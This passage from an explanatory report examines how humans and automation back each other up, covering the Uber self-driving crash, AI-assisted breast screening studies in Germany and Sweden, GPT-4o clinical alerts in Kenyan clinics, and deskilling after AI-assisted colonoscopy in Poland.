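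### Whether the backup should carry the blame

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, so it left that to prosecutors. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. It had taken the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with the company. The case then went back to Maricopa County, and Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

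The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Uber's rules banned operators from using phones while operating a car, and its training covered pedestrians who cross in unexpected places. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

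Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work phone, reading a messaging app that Uber employees used, while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no activity. If she was reading work messages, Uber would bear more responsibility for the distraction, though she would still have been looking away from the road.

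The defence also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen," one of her lawyers said. Uber had acknowledged that it underestimated how difficult the cars would be for their drivers, according to Streetsblog USA (2019).

Visual Expert, a human-factors website, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by describing how badly people supervise automation and then concluding that Vasquez caused the crash. The two conflict less than it claims, because people can put a phone away even if they can't stay alert indefinitely. But the criticism weakens the NTSB's estimate of what an attentive operator would have done. The NTSB based that estimate on sight lines and braking distances, but people supervising automation tend to react later than drivers, and some in Victor's track test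 crashed while looking at the obstacle.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post for the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect a backup driver to respond instantly. The difficulty of doing so would be a good defence for a driver who had been watching the road and reacted too late, but it is less convincing for Vasquez, who had looked away for most of the time she had to act.

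Vasquez can be at fault for using a phone, and Uber for making her attention the last protection against a failure it should have expected. Punishing her does little about Uber's reliance on her attention. Uber's operators already risked losing their jobs if they used a phone, and at least 18 used one anyway. Penalties may work better when people expect to be caught, as the Munich taxi drivers could expect to be once their company began charging them for repairs. Uber had the cameras to enforce its rule but seldom looked at the recordings.

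## Breast screening in Germany, where AI works before and after the radiologist

Like Uber's test operators, radiologists who read screening mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, look for a problem that is almost never there. They do this hundreds of times a week. Some radiologists in Germany have used AI software that labels many exams as normal before anyone reads them and shows an alert after a radiologist has called a highly suspicious exam normal. The same doctor can therefore back up the AI and be backed up by it within a few minutes.

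### Double reading and the two AI functions

The German programme screens women aged 50 to 69. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently, which is called double reading. If either finds the exam suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound and sometimes a biopsy. The recall rate is the share of screened women who are recalled, and the detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer, so a programme tries to raise its detection rate without recalling more women.

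Double reading is itself a form of backup, but it still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures from 2011 to 2016 showing that the German programme detected only 70% to 72% of cancers. Some of the rest were not yet visible on the images, but the readers missed others that were.

The software, Vara MG, uses two sets of AI models. Its developers tuned one to miss as few cancers as possible and the other to raise few false alarms. The first labels about 60% of exams "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, which is called normal triaging. The second picks out roughly the most suspicious 1.5% of exams for the safety net. The radiologist first reads these exams without help, and the software shows an alert only if the radiologist calls one normal. It then marks the suspicious area and asks the radiologist to confirm or change the decision. For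 the remaining exams, the radiologist sees no AI judgement.

The safety net is human-primary, but normal triaging is close to automation-primary because the AI judges first and the radiologist is left to catch its mistakes.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, had tested this combination on past exams. At two sites that had supplied no training data, the AI alone found 84.6% of the cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist, and it also flagged more healthy women. But when the AI decided only the clearest exams and radiologists decided the rest, the combination found 2.6 percentage points more cancers than a radiologist alone, with slightly fewer false alarms. The calculation assumed that radiologists would always follow the AI on the clearest exams, which could be tested only by giving them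 the software.

### The PRAIM study

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, reported the results when radiologists used it. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists chose between Vara's viewer and the usual software for each exam, so assignment was not random. An exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer, and in more than half of the 260,739 AI-supported exams only one did. The other 201,079 exams formed the control group.

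The detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (plausibly between 6% and 31%). The increase did not come from recalling more women, since the recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These figures are adjusted, and the raw detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the "normal" label in their list before choosing a viewer. Some read all the exams labelled normal in Vara's viewer and then switched for the rest to their usual software, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious areas. This moved women with cancer into the control group and made the AI look less useful than it was.

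Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan to correct for this. They accounted for which radiologists had read each exam and whether the AI had labelled it normal, and gave most weight to exams that were about equally likely to be read either way. The same analysis found almost no effect for a sham intervention, which suggests that the correction worked, though it is still a weaker guarantee than random assignment. Vara employees co-wrote both this study and the earlier one.

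### What the safety net caught

In the AI group, 3,959 exams were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. Radiologists had already found 1,726 of them suspicious, so no alert appeared. Alerts appeared for the other 2,233, fewer than 1% of all exams in the group. Radiologists changed their decision in 1,077 of these cases. Clinics recalled 541 of the women, and 204 had cancer.

About one alert in 11 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis. That is a lot of false alarms, but alerts were rare, and each had to go through a consensus conference before the woman could be recalled. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, roughly twice the share among all recalled women. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, so they were not simply following the software.

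The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, most of the difference between the two groups. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. Most of them probably would have been, but the second radiologist might have flagged some of the exams anyway.

The strength of this backup can be roughly estimated. If double reading finds 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women and that is about 71% of the total, it misses about 2.3. A safety net that finds 0.8 of those 2.3 still misses about two-thirds, so *b* is about 0.66. Radiologists would have to miss about 50% more cancers to cancel the benefit. As with emergency braking, the overall result already includes the effect of any care they stop taking.

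### What the "normal" label did

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams the AI labelled normal, 30 seconds on exams without a label and 99 seconds on safety-net exams. The normal label may have encouraged them to hurry, but the AI gives it to the easiest exams, which they would have read faster anyway. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group.

The cancers in labelled exams are a better test, because the AI has missed them and the radiologists have to find them without its help. The software analysed every woman's images, whether or not her radiologists used Vara's viewer, so the control group had such exams too.

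| Exams the AI labelled normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Consensus conferences per 10,000 | 519 | 509 |
| Recalls per 10,000 | 123 | 108 |
| Biopsies per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers in these exams instead of 20. The label may therefore have led them to overlook about 16 cancers, which would be consistent with automation bias.

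This figure is unreliable for three reasons. With only 45 cancers, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in 20. Radiologists also chose which viewer to use, so someone who noticed something odd in a labelled exam had a reason to finish it in the usual software. If the second reader used that software too, any cancer would count towards the control group. Finally, some control readers had probably seen the label because it was visible in the list, which would make its true effect larger than the gap suggests.

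The rest of the table also fits poorly with the idea that radiologists approved labelled exams with little scrutiny. If they had, fewer of these exams should have reached a consensus conference. But the share of exams sent to conference was almost the same in both groups, and slightly more women were recalled in the AI group. The gap appears only at the biopsy stage, after further tests. Perhaps there were fewer cancers among the exams that radiologists chose to read in Vara's viewer.

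Eisemann and colleagues remark that the label "may exploit automation bias", which they consider an advantage because a radiologist who sees the label may be less likely to recall a healthy woman. The raw recall figures for labelled exams show no sign of this, although the same self-selection affects them. Even if the label led radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net found more than twelve times as many in the same group.

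Eisemann and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if nobody had read the labelled exams. The detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%. The recall rate would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer exams to read.

This shows that reading the labelled exams achieved little. Radiologists in the AI group found one cancer for about every 7,700 of them. At the average of 39 seconds per exam, each cancer took one radiologist some 84 hours to find. They also recalled 1,885 women who turned out not to have cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, and detected cancers were nearly 50 times rarer in these exams than in screening as a whole. Radiologists reading exams labelled normal therefore have a particularly hard monitoring task.

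Leaving the exams unread would end that job, but it would also remove a way to notice if the AI got worse. Vara updated its AI models three times during the study, and a clinic may also change its X-ray equipment. AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* mentions research published in March 2026 which found that having no human read low-risk mammograms may be safe and effective. In Europe, the law may be an obstacle. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, a Norwegian study, interprets the EU's AI Act as requiring people to oversee AI decisions in health care, but adds that a clearer definition of oversight might allow AI to read low-risk exams alone.

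### Whether the AI or the radiologist should judge first

PRAIM cannot separate the effects of the AI's timing and its accuracy, because the label and the safety net covered different exams. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) varied only the timing. In that study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's predictions together with the image. The other eight had to record their own diagnoses before seeing the predictions, and could then change them.

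When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of diagnoses agreed with it if the radiologist saw the AI's result first, compared with 65% if the radiologist judged first. On the findings that experts agree about most, seeing the AI's result first raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when the AI was wrong. Overall performance was much the same, and judging first took no longer.

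The veterinary radiologists who judged first made too little use of the AI, which was more accurate than they were. They changed 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. In PRAIM, by contrast, radiologists changed their decision after 48% of alerts. The difference may be due to how the systems presented disagreements. Vara's software rarely interrupted the radiologist, but when it did, it pointed to one area and required an answer. The veterinary radiologists had 33 AI predictions to compare with their own for every dog, and could move on without responding to any of them.

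Other experiments have tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45.5%. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch expressed surprise that even highly experienced radiologists were affected.

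That experiment did not include readings without AI. A British study did, and it found wrong reassurance especially harmful. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists detected a median of 71% of cancers without AI, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed they looked less at the cancers the AI had missed. A wrong "normal" label in PRAIM is the same kind of error.

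Experience seems to protect radiologists better against false alarms than against misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small experiment with brain scans, false AI findings led inexperienced readers to rate only 23% of healthy scans as unremarkable, instead of 63%, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that Paola Clauser, in an editorial on the British study, noted that experienced radiologists handled false alarms well but tended to be misled by the AI's misses. As in the flight experiments, a false alarm gives people something to check, unlike a miss.

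Radiologists who judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation are not guaranteed to stay independent of it either. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases. Time pressure may also increase reliance on AI, since pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* relied on it more when they had to hurry, and screening radiologists read very quickly.

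Like the aids in the flight experiments, the AI in these studies was wrong much more often than a real product. Dratsch's fake system was wrong on 30% of the main test, while PRAIM's radiologists found only 45 cancers among 262,055 exams labelled normal. The sizes of the effects therefore do not apply to clinics. AI support also does not always make people look less carefully. Hall (2025) reported an experiment in *Mammography Study* in which 12 radiologists looked longer at suspicious areas when they had AI support, without taking more time overall.

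### The Swedish trial

The Swedish trial MASAI avoided PRAIM's self-selection problem by randomly assigning nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. According to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, the AI gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams scoring 9 or less, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but saw the AI's marks on the image only after finishing their own reading.

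Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to create a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is very unlikely in a low-scoring exam should raise fewer false alarms, and those who know that it is fairly common in high-scoring exams should miss fewer cancers. This uses the effect of rarity by gathering most of the cancers where radiologists expect to find them. The radiologists still did not simply follow the score. They had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

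Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, and needed 44% fewer readings. The number of women recalled unnecessarily was almost the same (772 and 765). Detection increased more than in an interim analysis. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have got used to the system and trusted it more, so growing trust can be an advantage when the AI is good.

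The final results came a year later, when researchers could count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The reduction could be due to chance, but the results showed that replacing most second readings with AI had not made screening meaningfully worse. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of all cancers found by the end of that period, compared with 73.8% without.

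MASAI tested the whole procedure, so it does not show whether the benefit came from the score before the reading or the marks after it. The benefit also has not appeared in every study. AuntMinnie reports that Emily Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins found no significant change in detection or recall when AI assisted American radiologists, who read each mammogram alone.

### Overdiagnosis

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to treatment that cannot help her. In the formula, overdiagnosis belongs in *f*, the harm that the backup itself causes. It is much harder to count than a false alarm, which further tests expose, because the biopsy does find cancer and the case counts as a success in the statistics.

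The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are confined to a milk duct and may never spread. In PRAIM, its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, an increase that accounts for more than half of the extra cancers. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Ductal carcinoma in situ also made up 30% of the cancers found through the safety net, compared with 19% of all cancers in the study.

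The Swedish results look better, since 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive and the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ did not increase. A European expert panel concluded in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that this pattern suggests a benefit rather than overdiagnosis. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade 1, which usually grows most slowly.

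The interval cancers don't settle the question either. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without, so screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Because women were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that AI found years early or cancers that would never have come to light. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, leaving them out would reduce the share of cancers detected with AI from 80.5% to about 77%, and the advantage over ordinary screening would shrink by more than half.

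The next screening round can help to settle this, because if AI found the cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group next time. The 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected in Germany offer another test. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women concerned for two to three years. If many develop invasive cancer, the radiologists should have accepted more of the safety net's alerts. If very few do, rejecting the alerts spared some women unnecessary treatment.

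## An AI that checks clinicians' decisions in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to check entire consultations, from the patient's history to the prescription. This is a broader task than that of the safety net in German breast screening, which looks for one disease in one kind of image. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year supervised internship and can diagnose and prescribe independently. The arrangement is human-primary because the officer examines the patient, writes the notes and decides what to do, while the model looks for mistakes in what the officer has written.

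### How AI Consult works

The first version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button to ask for it. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that officers used it in 22% of visits between February and October 2024. Use rose from 4% to 47% over that time, but overconfidence probably kept some officers from asking, so the tool couldn't catch errors they didn't suspect.

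In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs in the background of every visit. As Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the model reads the record each time the officer finishes a section, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means it has found no problem. A yellow bell, which the officer can open or ignore, signals a moderate concern. A red message pops up for a serious concern, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but does not have to change anything.

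Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and was uncomfortable taking it back. Early versions also produced too many red alerts about missing details in the history. In one test, acknowledging an alert triggered a new check of the half-finished notes, which led to another alert.

Korom and colleagues describe a consultation with a child aged two and a half who had vomited four times and had an inflamed throat. The officer ordered a blood count and a test for streptococcus, the usual bacterial cause of a sore throat. The streptococcus test was negative, but the blood count showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. The officer diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis. The AI then issued a red alert stating that the blood count indicated anaemia, which the diagnosis had left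 out. It recommended looking for a cause such as iron deficiency, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. The alert contained no objection to the diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis, despite the negative test.

An alert can also send an officer back to the patient. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She said he would have just gone home without a yellow alert, which suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

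### The 2025 study

From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics access to the new version. Korom and colleagues report comparing 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579.

A group of 108 doctors, 29 of them Kenyan, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits. The doctors knew nothing about the tool or the study. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March on, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it.

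In the formula from the first section, a 13% reduction means that *k* × *b* is about 0.87, so AI Consult was a much weaker backup than emergency braking. It still helped in many visits because errors were so common. The published figures imply that about 57% of visits without AI Consult contained a treatment error, compared with 49% with it. The model missed many errors, as the doctors found treatment errors in 34% of visits where its last signal about the treatment was green. They found none in about a third of the visits where that signal was red, so many of those alerts may have been false alarms.

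According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the company paid for the study and advised Penda on developing the tool. OpenAI also selected the doctors who rated the notes, and its employees worked on the analysis and the paper. Assignment was random and the doctors did not know which visits involved AI Consult, which limits how far OpenAI's involvement could have biased the results.

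A more serious problem is that the doctors saw only the notes. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters versus 490, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Korom and colleagues repeated the ratings with two of OpenAI's models, one of which found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with the doctors' 13%. They suggest that the models may have rated officers with AI Consult more favorably because those officers had already revised their notes to pass a similar model's checks.

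### Coaching and learning

During the first month, AI Consult made little difference, and officers who could see its alerts mostly did not act on them. The tool also ran silently for officers without access, so Penda could count the alerts they would have seen. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved.

Penda then started coaching. Colleagues at each clinic explained how to use the tool, and managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. Penda also told each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

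| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Coaching explains only part of the later improvement, because Penda also fixed alerts that had been slow or had failed to appear. But the headline results come from combining the tool with several weeks of personal coaching, so a clinic that only installs the software may get results closer to those of the first month.

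The alerts also show that having a backup did not make officers careless. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among officers who could not see the alerts. In the formula, *k* fell below 1. As with the lane-change warnings in the Michigan driving trial, frequent correction seems to have taught people better habits.

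Some of this may reflect officers learning to write notes that the model wouldn't flag, for example by always entering the vital signs, since the model's output determined what counted as a problem. The study also lasted less than three months and did not test how officers worked without the tool afterward, so it cannot rule out deskilling. The officers' extra care also took time, with the median visit lasting 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without.

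### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a team that included some of the same researchers began a trial to find out whether patients did better with AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. The researchers counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, the patient had come back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or more specialised care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

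Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of patients without one, and an odds ratio below 1 means lower odds with AI. The raw figures give a ratio of about 1.08, but the trial's main result was an adjusted ratio of 0.77.

The two results can differ because the trial assigned officers at random, not patients, and the officers in each group saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and only 24 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than others, whichever group has more patients at those clinics will look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

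| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. The trial adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, some of whom may see harder cases.

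The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it does not show that AI Consult helped. The true odds ratio could plausibly be from 0.55, a large benefit, to 1.08, a slight harm. Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13%. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

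Officers with AI Consult produced better notes. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Spending on antibiotics was also 15 cents lower per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. But officers showed no clear improvement in several specific decisions, including using antibiotics correctly for feverish patients and diagnosing hypertension or malnutrition.

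### Warnings that officers did not heed

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They considered the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49% of cases, mostly so in another 42%, and unsafe or inappropriate to any degree in only about 4%. The officers followed 19.5% of the advice fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored 23.2%. The physicians thought 71.6% of these responses were unjustified.

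| Officer's response to the advice | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 |
| Ignored it | 18 | 214 |

Only 15 of the 716 unjustified responses involved following the advice fully. The officers mostly used their aid too little, unlike Skitka's students, who had trusted theirs too readily.

A warning prevents an error only if somebody acts on it. If AI Consult flagged every error but officers corrected only those for which they fully followed the advice, about 80% of errors would still get through, so *b* would be about 0.8. If officers also corrected half of the errors for which they partly followed the advice, *b* would still be about 0.5. Emergency brakes avoid this problem because they act without the driver's agreement.

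The earlier, on-request version had a similar problem. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 visits in which an officer had asked for advice. In 62% of them, the officer changed nothing afterwards. The final notes reflected 58% of the model's harmful recommendations. When officers' first notes contained a risk, they reduced it in only 22% of visits.

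When the researchers re-examined the advice they had rated most harmful, they found that most of it had failed to correct a mistake already in the notes. An officer could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, but usually had to change a decision to follow good advice. This may be why officers seemed to prefer bad advice to good.

Alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings because there are too many, may be part of the reason. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. They did not find that clinicians became less responsive to a new alert over time, which suggests that receiving too many alerts at once mattered more than gradually getting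 used to them. By contrast, *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a hospital emergency department where clinicians used the system steadily less over four weeks.

Some of Penda's officers complained of alert fatigue. One said that AI Consult flagged injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Alerts were also frequent. Between a third and a half of visits in the 2025 study began with a red alert, whereas the German safety net showed radiologists an alert on only 2,233 of 260,739 exams, or about 0.9%.

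But fatigue does not explain the trial's results very well. Officers followed most of the advice at least partly, so they must have read it. They may have had too little time to follow the rest. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when it was awkward to change the prescription. The trial offered officers no incentive to heed the alerts, although Penda's coaching had halved the number of alerts left unresolved a few months before.

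Missed or ignored alerts can have serious consequences. During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because alerts did not always appear at that stage. A young adult with chest pain died in the group whose clinicians had no access to AI Consult. The tool had flagged that case too, but in the background, without showing the clinician an alert.

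Penda could make the alerts binding, but some of the model's advice is wrong, and all of it is based only on what the officer has typed. The physicians who judged most responses unjustified also had only the records, while the officer had the patient in the room. Some officers they criticised may have had good reasons they did not write down.

### Fewer errors without better outcomes

Even a backup that people heed may not measurably improve patients' health. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, a researcher on the trial, points out that many illnesses treated in primary care get better on their own. A child with a cold recovers whether or not the officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic. The prescription is still an error, because it wastes money and encourages resistant bacteria,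 but it will not appear as a treatment failure two weeks later.

Patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure too. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Presumably, some patients wanted medicine they did not need and looked elsewhere if the officer refused.

The notes may have improved more than the care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026). Community health workers with a three-year diploma examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

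The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced this by less than one percentage point. But the health workers reported for 95% of patients that the feedback had helped them provide better care. They followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that would bring their plan closer to the physician's.

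Academic doctors then reviewed the written records of 59 of these patients and found a clear improvement, with errors falling by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients reported a fall of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. A gap like this would appear if the feedback made plans more convincing to a reader without making them much better for the patient. Both Kenyan studies counted errors by having doctors read notes, so they may have overstated the benefit in the same way.

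The Nigerian health workers had a different tool and no coaching from colleagues, so their results may not apply to Penda. The academics may also have been right. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled hypertension. The model recommended more treatment for these patients, and the academics expected it to do more good. Hypertension causes most of its harm over years, so a 14-day follow-up would not show which group of doctors had judged better.

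## Colonoscopy in Poland after doctors got used to AI detection

The Kenyan studies left open whether using AI Consult weakened the officers' own skills. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI for colonoscopies on some days but not on others, which made it possible to look for such a loss of skill.

### Searching the bowel with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the bowel wall on a screen while slowly pulling the camera out. The doctor looks for polyps, which are small growths on the wall, and especially adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer if they aren't removed.

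The AI analyses the same video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The arrangement is human-primary because the doctor steers the camera and decides whether the box contains a real polyp. But the box may appear before the doctor has noticed anything, whereas the German safety net comes only after the radiologist's judgement. Because the AI helps continuously, the doctor gets less practice at searching without it and may start waiting for boxes, much as pilots waited for the altitude chime. The AI also cannot mark a polyp hidden from the camera behind a fold, so looking behind folds still depends entirely on the doctor.

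The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it. The rate does not show how many adenomas the doctor missed, because nobody knows how many patients had one.

### The fall in detection without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at the four clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their experience averaged nearly 28 years. The clinics were taking part in a trial in which the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in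 the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 procedures after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

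The rate fell at all four clinics, and only four doctors improved, but the drop was much larger among the five female doctors (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the 14 male doctors (from 25.2% to 22.4%). The men's drop could be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the later colonoscopies but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the lost detections.

The clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible reason, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary period. That could explain why rates fell further at some clinics than at others, but not why they fell at all four.

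### Other explanations for the fall

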